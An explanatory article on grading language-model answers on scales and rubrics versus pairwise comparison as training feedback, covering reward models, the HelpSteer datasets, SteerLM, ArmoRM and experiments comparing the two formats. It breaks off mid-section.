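# Grading on scales and rubrics as feedback for training language models

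## How does grading an answer differ from comparing two answers?

Absolute grading means judging a language model's answer on a defined scale or against a rubric (a written set of criteria), without comparing it with another answer. The usual alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a grader reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train language models on both kinds of judgment. Comparisons dominated in the early 2020s, but more developers have since turned to grades, particularly those based on rubrics.

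### How feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. This pretraining leaves it fluent and well informed, but a likely continuation of a text is often not a helpful answer to a request, so developers train the model further on human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that much later work has adapted. Researchers at OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that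 people tend to prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and r(x, y) for the reward, training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

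r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y in reply to x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the model before this step. The second term penalises drift from that starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of answer it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse into producing a single high-scoring reply.

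This loop uses one number per answer and works the same way with any source of that number, such as a reward model trained on comparisons, a regression reward model (trained to predict the grade a person gave), or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers directly). Ouyang and colleagues also collected grades. Their contractors rated answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and filled in yes-or-no labels, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice. The researchers used these grades and labels to evaluate their models, and trained the reward model on the rankings.

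### One prompt, four formats

Suppose a user writes: "In two sentences, tell me when and why the Berlin Wall fell." Answer A keeps to two sentences, but gives the year as 1991 and puts the fall down to the end of the Soviet Union. Answer B gives the right date, 9 November 1989, and explains that after weeks of mass protest an East German official mistakenly announced that new travel rules took effect at once. It takes five paragraphs to do so. One grader might judge the two answers like this:

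| Format | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | loses | wins |
| One Likert grade, 0 to 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribute grades, 0 to 4 | correctness 0, coherence 4, verbosity 1 | correctness 4, coherence 4, verbosity 4 |
| Rubric: gives the year 1989 | no | yes |
| Rubric: names the protests or the announcement | no | yes |
| Rubric: keeps to two sentences | yes | no |

The comparison records only that B beat A. The record would be the same if both answers had been excellent or both useless, and useless pairs are common. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, people can also vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, and about 17% of them rated both answers bad. If voters had been required to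 pick one of the two answers, each of those votes would have been recorded as a win for one model.

Some comparison datasets have patched the format in a similar way. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate how strongly they preferred one answer on a six-step scale with no tie, and added the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers then left those judgments out of the data. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve the option for pairs in which both answers would earn a 1 or a 2 for helpfulness, so the comparison still depends on a grade. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out another drawback of a forced choice, which is that it looks the same in the data whether the person found the case clear, felt torn over a weighty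 matter, or thought too little was at stake to care.

Comparisons also do not record why an answer was chosen. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied a platform on which clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and also graded each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinicians chose an answer they had graded lower on a given safety criterion only 2% to 4% of the time, depending on the criterion. But in 39% to 46% of cases, the chosen answer had a grade no higher than the rejected one. Nearly all of those cases were ties, and a tie between two safe answers is not a concern. However, someone who sees only the votes cannot tell such a tie from a choice based on safety, or two safe answers from two dangerous ones.

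A single Likert grade, a position on an ordered scale with a few steps, shows that neither Berlin Wall answer is much good, but it is coarse. Wang and colleagues' annotators graded each answer on a five-step scale before comparing it with the other. When two answers had the same helpfulness grade, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Graders may also leave much of the scale unused. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a pilot in which people graded research questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of the grades were 1 or 5.

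Grades on separate attributes show where each answer went wrong, for example that one has factual errors and the other is too long. To train on these grades, though, a developer usually has to combine them into one number, which means deciding how much correctness to give up for a shorter answer. A person who compares the two answers makes the same trade-off, but their choice doesn't record how they weighed correctness against length.

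With a rubric, the weights set the trade-off between criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, in which each criterion contributes its weight times the answer's score on it. If the Berlin Wall rubric gave 3 points for the year, 2 for the cause and 1 for the length, A would earn 1 point out of 6 and B would earn 5. The Likert grades put the same answers one step apart. A rubric author who cared most about following instructions could instead give 3 points for length and 1 for each of the others, and A would win by 3 to 2. An error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score, so B would lose no points if it also falsely claimed that the Wall ran the whole length of the border between East and West Germany.

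### What a score means on another prompt

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score, and the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Graders prefer an answer with a 1-point lead about 73% of the time, and one with a 3-point lead about 95% of the time. To fit the scores, researchers minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over all comparisons. The loss falls as the winner's lead grows.

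The loss for training a reward model on comparisons depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change it. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A reward model trained this way could give 7 to a poor answer about cooking and 2 to a superb one about tax law, and still fit its data perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device". This limit comes more from the data than from the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to answers to the same prompt, although researchers normally collect them that way.

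Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes the loss of a regression reward model, but not that of a model trained on comparisons. The regression loss is (r(x, y) − h)², where h is the grade a person gave, so adding 100 points to each score would make the loss very large.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same best policy, since the policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given. The offset therefore matters less in the training loop than when a developer pools answers to many prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested pooling with small reward models trained on human helpfulness grades from 0 to 4. Some of the models used the full regression loss, and others used a loss that ignored each prompt's average grade.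 In the larger of two sizes, the models that ignored the averages were slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs right, against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across prompts had an average grade 0.118 points lower. This difference in grade was small, but it appeared in every matched pair of training runs.

Grades can support this use only if a 3 means the same thing on every prompt, and the evidence on that is mixed. About a quarter of the variation in helpfulness grades lies between prompts in HelpSteer (2023), a dataset of graded answers from the chip maker NVIDIA, but almost none does in its successor, HelpSteer2. The two datasets differ in their answers, graders and grading procedure, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the effects of these differences.

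A grade should also mean the same thing over time, but on Chatbot Arena it did not. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters also grew harsher. Across the wider data for 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Better models had probably raised people's expectations, which affects a verdict of "bad" far more than a choice between two answers. These voters had no written definition of "bad", so a scale with defined steps might have drifted less.

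Defining the steps of a grading scale takes work that comparisons do not require. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used a language model to judge the same features of conversations both ways. For ratings from 0 to 10, the researchers had to define a scale, anchor it on the whole population of replies, and push the judge away from the middle, because its ratings otherwise piled up between 5 and 7. However, rating took only 2,400 calls to the judge, while comparing took 32,000.

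Grading saves more judgments as the number of answers grows. Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments and grading them takes n, so a hundred answers need 4,950 comparisons or 100 grades. Ranking several answers at once narrows the gap. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.

### Attributes, rubrics and constitutions

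Written criteria can apply to every prompt or to just one. HelpSteer uses the same attributes for every prompt. Its guidelines defined each attribute and what each rating level required, and about 200 annotators applied them. A rubric for a single prompt can be far more concrete, like the one requiring the year 1989, but someone has to write a new one for each prompt. For the medical benchmark HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). This survey borrows its terms from education: a holistic judgment gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items.

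A constitution is a set of general principles, such as honesty or harmlessness. Like a set of attributes, it applies to all prompts, but it need not come with a scale, and the judge has to work out what each principle requires in each case. Shan and Shao treat a constitution as P(R), a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric as a draw from P(R|x), the distribution once the prompt x is known. They use this notation to classify methods and do not suggest that every system calculates these distributions.

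Developers of commercial models have adopted criteria of these kinds, and some now use rubric scores directly as the reward. Shan and Shao cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-playing data include creativity and expressiveness, which two careful graders could easily score differently.

### Measuring whether graders agree

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different graders give the same answer the same grade. The plain percentage can mislead, because graders who say "yes" to nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

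κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders check 100 answers against the criterion "the answer is correct". Both say yes to 80 answers and both say no to 5. Only the first says yes to 10, and only the second says yes to 5. They agree on 85% of the answers. But the first says yes 90% of the time and the second 85%, so if they guessed independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of answers. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If both graders had said yes half the time, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

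On a scale with several steps, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 4 as much worse than one between 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues obtained a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their annotators' raw preferences. They then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair of answers and dropped the pairs on which even those were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843, a figure that reflects the filtering as much as the annotators' agreement.

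The wording of the criteria seems to matter as well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings by both methods and agreed more when comparing than when grading, in all 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The gap was widest for the overall verdict and narrowest for the use of colour, an order that fits how much the rubric left each criterion open to interpretation. This gives some reason to expect that more precise criteria would bring grades closer together.

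Kappa measures how much graders agree, but not why they agree. If a new rubric raises kappa from 0.3 to 0.8, the graders may have found words for a standard they already half shared, or each may privately reject the rubric and apply it because the job requires it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric can carry cultural, political or institutional biases that people then treat as objective standards. If graders do come to share a standard, they have what voting theory calls a common language of grades, a scale whose grades mean the same to everyone who uses them. Majority judgment, a voting method in which the option with the highest median grade wins, depends on one. For models that learn from grades, the central question is whether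 written criteria lead graders to share a standard or only to apply the standard of whoever wrote the criteria.

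## How do grades on several attributes train a model?

Comparisons do not record why people preferred an answer, so a reward model trained on them can learn a shortcut, such as that longer answers are better. In *HelpSteer*, NVIDIA's researchers tried to record the reasons by collecting grades from 0 to 4 for each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

### Collecting the grades

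The researchers started with 10,459 prompts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. Many prompts contained a long text to summarise, rewrite or search for facts. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt, and 37,120 answers remained after quality checks.

About 200 contractors in the United States graded the answers. They first took a training course and, as a final test, graded 35 sample answers. Each answer then went to one contractor, who graded it without comparing it with the others.

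The contractors worked from written guidelines. The definition of correctness begins "The response is based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes" and goes on to require that the answer cover everything in the instruction. The guidelines then describe each grade, roughly as follows:

| Grade | Correctness |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely wrong, irrelevant, or an attempt at the wrong task |
| 1 | Mostly wrong or incomplete, with some correct elements |
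| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information, more or less in line with the request |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, with a little missing and nothing misleading |
| 4 | Fully accurate, with the task done and no necessary detail missing |

For complexity and verbosity, a higher grade does not mean a better answer. Complexity runs from language that a child can follow to the professional language of a lawyer or doctor. Verbosity runs from the shortest possible reply to a long-winded one, relative to what the prompt asked for, so two answers of the same length to different prompts can get different grades.

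One sample prompt in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that only copies the passage's first sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Two proper summaries each get 4 for all three attributes and differ only in complexity, where one gets 3 and the other 2.

### Correctness and helpfulness

Across the whole dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Together, these four grades explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, which the researchers took as a sign that the four attributes cover most of what makes an answer helpful.

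Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness grades, as measured by the square of the correlation between the two. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together added only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence also correlates with helpfulness, but mostly in answers whose correctness grade already predicts the helpfulness grade.

The guidelines may partly explain why correctness and helpfulness scores are correlated. An answer that attempts the wrong task gets 0 for correctness, and one that misses the point of the request gets 0 for helpfulness, but these are often the same failure. The prompts probably contributed too, since an accurate and complete summary is usually helpful. Contractors may also have based both scores on one overall impression, which the correlations can't rule out.

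The overlap between correctness and helpfulness grew in the successor dataset, HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report a correlation of 0.943 between the two grades, so one predicts the other with a typical error of about 0.4 of a step. They suggest that newer models write so coherently that factual accuracy accounts for most of the remaining differences in helpfulness. They also merged several people's grades for each answer, which likely raised the correlation by removing some random error. Graders in both datasets treated correctness and helpfulness as nearly the same quality, but verbosity was much more distinct, with a correlation with helpfulness of only 0.06 in HelpSteer2.

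### Asking a model for the grades you want

NVIDIA collected these grades for a training method called SteerLM. Its inventors, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, objected that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback builds in values that users can't adjust afterwards. They wanted users to be able to choose the attributes of an answer when they ask for it. Their method has four steps:

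1. Train a model to predict grades. Dong and colleagues used Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations with human labels for qualities such as humour and toxicity. The model read a prompt and an answer and wrote out the grades as text, for example "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. Use this model to label more data. It graded a second dataset of 348,600 conversations, which had comparisons but no grades. Some people grade more harshly than others, and using one model for all the labels evens out such differences.
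3. Fine-tune the policy to write each answer given the prompt and the answer's grades. Poor answers are useful here too, because they come with low grades and teach the policy what a low grade looks like.
4. Ask the policy for answers of the highest quality, grade what it writes with the model from the first step, and fine-tune it again on those answers with the grades they actually earned.

The policy's training in the third step minimises

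−Σ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, v is the list of grades and yₜ is the next word (or part of a word) in the answer. This is the ordinary loss for imitating text, with the grades added to what the policy reads. Whoever uses the finished model supplies v. For their main tests, Dong and colleagues requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else, but they point out that a game developer might want a rude character and request high toxicity.

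The HelpSteer researchers simplified the method by dropping the fourth step, which had brought little benefit, and by replacing the model that wrote grades as text with one that predicted them as numbers. They fine-tuned the policy only on Open Assistant conversations, so it was never trained on the answers that the 200 contractors had graded. The contractors' grades affected the policy only through the prediction model, which learned from them and then labelled the Open Assistant answers.

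The grades had a large effect. The researchers trained two copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B on the same conversations, one with grades (the SteerLM model) and one without. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, the SteerLM model scored 7.54 and the other copy 6.29. Conventional reinforcement learning on human comparisons reached 7.21 and took nearly five times as much computing. Some of the gain may come from length, since the researchers requested the highest verbosity from the SteerLM model and its answers were twice as long as the other copy's. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's chat version of Llama 2 wrote even longer answers and scored 6.86. Twelve volunteers who ranked answers without knowing their source also preferred the SteerLM model to Meta's in 57.5% of cases.

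It is less clear that the policy learned what each attribute means. The researchers retrained it several times, leaving out one attribute each time. Without the correctness grades, the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.561 to 0.547, and the researchers concluded that the policy was using those grades as intended. But the score fell further without the grades for coherence (0.538), complexity (0.537) or verbosity (0.522), and rose to 0.575 without those for helpfulness. If the correctness grades had been the main source of factual accuracy, leaving them out should have lowered the score the most.

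Requests for length worked well. As the researchers raised the requested verbosity, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Requests for complexity had a weaker effect, raising the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

SteerLM's training does not check whether an answer earns the grades that the user requested. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues added such a check in a version called SteerLM 2.0. They used Bayes' rule to define an ideal policy for a prompt x and requested grades a:

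P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The policy should be likely to write an answer if an ordinary fine-tuned model would write it and the reward model would probably give it the requested grades. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, weighted each answer by these two criteria, and trained the policy to favour those with the most weight. After two rounds, its score on MT-Bench had risen from 8.17 to 8.28, but its scores on two other tests of helpfulness did not improve.

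The HelpSteer researchers had asked for answers graded 4 on both complexity and verbosity, but Wang, Dong and colleagues got better answers by asking for 2. Answers in the new dataset were on average three times as long as those in HelpSteer, while the wording of the grades had hardly changed, so the same grade seems to have meant a longer answer than before.

### Turning five grades into one reward

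HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA's own models wrote about 86% of the answers, the open model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote the rest. At least three annotators graded each answer. The researchers filtered out prompts that required knowledge of programming or languages other than English, because the annotators were not expected to have either.

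The main use of these grades was to train regression reward models. Such a model is a language model with a small extra layer, which takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer and turns it into five numbers, one for each attribute. Training minimises the squared error described earlier, averaged over the five attributes:

(1/5) Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − hₖ)²

Here rₖ is the predicted grade for attribute k and hₖ is the human grade. If the human grade for correctness is 4, a prediction of 3.2 has a squared error of 0.64, and a prediction of 2 has a squared error of 4. The best prediction under this loss is the average grade. If half of all graders would give an answer a 1 and half would give it a 3, the model should predict 2, even though no grader would give that grade.

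Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the developer multiplies each predicted grade by a weight and adds up the results. NVIDIA has published three sets of weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues used the first to train policies with their 70-billion-parameter reward model. On the page for that model, *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, NVIDIA recommends the second to anyone who wants a single score. The third is on the page for a larger model, *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*.

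| Weights | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, for training policies | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 70B model, recommended | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340B model, recommended | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

A sample from the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how much depends on these numbers. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No". The other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The guidelines give both answers full marks for correctness and coherence, but take a point off the second for helpfulness. With the recommended weights for the 70B model, the short answer wins:

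| Answer | Grades, in the order above | Reward, verbosity weight −0.4 | Reward, verbosity weight +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Full sentence | 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 | 6.7 | 8.3 |

With a weight of +0.4 on verbosity, the full sentence scores higher, and any weight above 0.05 is enough to reverse the order. The grades stay the same, so two developers could agree on every grade and still train their models towards different answers. The developer of a voice assistant might want the short reply, while the developer of a language-learning app might want the full sentence.

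The weight on complexity also reflects a preference. Under the recommended weights, the blue-light summary with harder vocabulary scores 8.45 and the simpler one 7.9, although both have full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A teacher of young children would probably want the reverse. Under the weights that Wang, Dong and colleagues used for training policies, the two summaries score the same.

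NVIDIA searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench rather than deriving them from a view about how people should write. RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so the weights reflect the preferences of whoever decided which answers were better. NVIDIA still made value judgments by choosing that benchmark as the standard and by ignoring complexity and verbosity when it trained policies. The search also slightly inflates the reward models' published accuracy, 88.8% for the smaller and 92.0% for the larger, because NVIDIA measured it on the same benchmark.

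A high weight on an attribute does not guarantee that the policy improves on it. Correctness had the largest weight in the reward used for reinforcement learning, yet training with that reward lowered the TruthfulQA score from 0.60 to 0.56. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that the policy became worse at answering multiple-choice questions because they were rare among the training prompts.

### Grades from a model and weights from the prompt

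Human grading at this scale is expensive, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report that each answer received five grades, for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality, and that a rubric defines five levels for each.

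The HelpSteer researchers distrusted GPT-4's grades because nobody knew its biases well and people had not checked the grades afterwards. They also noted that OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competing models. In 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledged that datasets built with GPT-4 were more effective for training than the older human ones.

Many developers who used UltraFeedback discarded most of the detail in its grades by turning them into comparisons, based on either the overall grade or the average of the other four. Averaging gives the four attributes equal weight, so a point of honesty counts as much as a point of instruction following.

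Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the separate grades. They also argued that no fixed set of weights suits every prompt, because safety should count for a lot when someone asks about something dangerous and for little when someone wants help with algebra. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 grades, which it learned by regression from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A second, small network reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is

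R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

where gᵢ(x) is the weight of attribute i for prompt x and rᵢ is its predicted grade. The subtraction deals with length. Most of the 19 grades tended to rise with verbosity, so the researchers chose each λᵢ to bring that correlation to zero on UltraFeedback's answers.

The small network learned its weights from ten datasets of comparisons. ArmoRM therefore learns to recognise the attributes from grades and how to trade them off from comparisons. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the reward model it was built on, which was trained only on comparisons. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, which has more than forty times as many parameters as ArmoRM, scored 89.3 on the same measure.

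Its designers hoped that people could inspect the weights and see whether the model judged answers for sensible reasons. An example on the model page for RLHFlow's *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1* raises doubts about this. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", yet the largest weight, 0.20, goes to an attribute called "code-complexity", followed by −0.11 for verbosity and 0.08 for instruction following. The code-complexity grade may track some other quality when the answer is ordinary prose, and the small network could have learned to rely on it if it helped predict people's choices. The weights show which output mattered, but the name of that output may be misleading.

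ArmoRM's predicted grades in the same example are closer to what a person would expect. The human grades on the HelpSteer attributes were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, and ArmoRM predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

### Uses since 2025

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), contains over 40,000 human judgments of which of two answers is better and by how much. The judgments cover general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. The dataset does not include the five attribute grades.

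Researchers have continued to use the older grades and the models trained on them, often to study how a model can serve people who want different things. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) required preferences that differ from those a policy was trained on, so the researchers simulated them by mixing pairs of attributes from ArmoRM's 19 outputs in different proportions. They then trained a small model on answers to HelpSteer2 prompts and tested it on five attributes, three of which were not used in training. This is much cheaper than recruiting people with different tastes, but the simulated preferences can reflect only what ArmoRM measures. In *reward-lens* (2026), researchers found that ArmoRM's preference between two answers forms in earlier layers than in a reward model with a single output, and at a depth that varies more from one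 pair to the next. They attribute this to ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights.

SteerLM has become a baseline for newer methods of control. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 361,018 conversations, with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels before each question, and compared it with a model that had learned to respond to such signals during pretraining. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer as a supplementary test of a method that changes a model's internal activations while it writes, without further training.

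In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned HelpSteer2 into a test of whether a model can choose answers for a particular person. They represented the person by a target grade on each of five attributes, with five levels per attribute, which gives 3,125 possible profiles. A language model reads the definition of each attribute and some graded examples, then grades the candidate answers. The system picks the answer whose grades have the smallest straight-line distance from the target grades.

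This rule can express a preference for medium-length answers, which a weighted sum cannot. A positive weight on verbosity always rewards longer answers, and a negative weight always rewards shorter ones. Suppose someone wants 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. On the question about religious comments, "No" is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, from that target, and the full sentence is 1 away. The system would choose the sentence over "No", and also over an equally correct reply that ran to several paragraphs and got 4 for verbosity.

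## Do grades and comparisons reach the same verdict?

A developer can turn grades into comparisons by declaring the answer with the higher grade the winner. If people who compared the same answers directly always picked the same winners, the choice between grades and comparisons would depend mostly on cost. Two experiments checked this and got results that look very different. In one, grades and comparisons disagreed on most pairs of answers, while in the other their correlation was 0.90.

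### Different people for each format

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowd workers graded single answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared answers in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's verdicts on each item, converted the grades into an order, and checked that order against the comparisons. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge about 42,000 pairs by both methods.

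The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged, and on 58% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs. (The paper's introduction swaps these totals, but its tables agree on them.) The disagreements break down as follows:

| Verdicts from grades and from comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
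| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. About 80% of the answers had a grade above 4, so many pairs had the same grade. But even when both formats produced a winner, the winners matched only 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the full tables, is about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for the model.

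Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured how consistent the workers were within one format by checking a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. Human grades and comparisons scored 63.1% against each other by the same method, so switching to other people and another format made about as much difference as switching to another person. A panel's verdict should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect, but the experiment can't show how large it was.

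GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the grades and the comparisons, so differences between people can't explain its results. For comparisons, the prompt told it to choose one answer, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed after they swapped the order of the answers. The order therefore decided the winner in the 47.1% of pairs recorded as ties. GPT-4's grades and comparisons were only somewhat more consistent with each other, disagreeing on 50% of pairs.

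### The same people for both formats

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had the same annotators grade both answers to a prompt and then say whether the better one was slightly better, better or much better. The difference between the two helpfulness grades correlated with the preference at 0.90. When the preference was strong, the grades differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases.

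The correlation can be this high even though annotators preferred one answer in 45.5% of equal-grade pairs, because a slight preference between two answers with the same grade barely lowers the correlation. Bansal and colleagues would have counted each of those preferences as a full disagreement.

The two experiments' results are closer than they look when both are counted the same way. About 27% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference had equal helpfulness grades, and annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of those, or about 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of pairs, the grades differed but the average preference rounded to zero. (Annotators could not vote for a tie, but the average rounds to zero if two of them call one response "slightly better" and a third says the same of the other.) So one format gave a tie and the other a winner in roughly 20% of pairs, against 45% for the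 crowd workers. Given the correlation, the two formats must rarely have picked opposite winners.

The design of the experiments could explain the remaining difference. A person who grades answers and then compares them brings the same tastes and misunderstandings to both tasks. Someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is also unlikely to prefer the second, if only to avoid contradicting themselves, so the correlation partly measures people's consistency with the grades they just gave. Wang and colleagues also removed a good deal of disagreement by filtering out outlying judgments.

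Their annotators saw both answers while grading, which may have made the grades partly comparative. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for two answers shown side by side. These ratings ordered the answers differently from separately collected ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as direct comparisons did. Seeing a second answer may therefore matter more than whether the grader gives a number or a choice, although ordinary disagreement probably inflated the 58% figure too.

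The guidelines also differed. Bansal and colleagues asked graders to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their subjective judgment. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare answers first on how well they followed instructions, then on correctness, formatting and clarity. Their annotators also gave written reasons for each preference. When a language model classified these reasons, 77.5% involved helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, but only 5.9% involved matters of style such as friendliness or humour. So the annotators were largely comparing the answers on qualities they had just graded.

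These guidelines also required annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. This affects how to read the 45.5%, because some preferences between answers with equal grades may come from this rule rather than from a difference in helpfulness too fine for the scale.

### Which format trains the better model

Bansal and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback is better for choosing answers. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's grades and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each instruction. Judges then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

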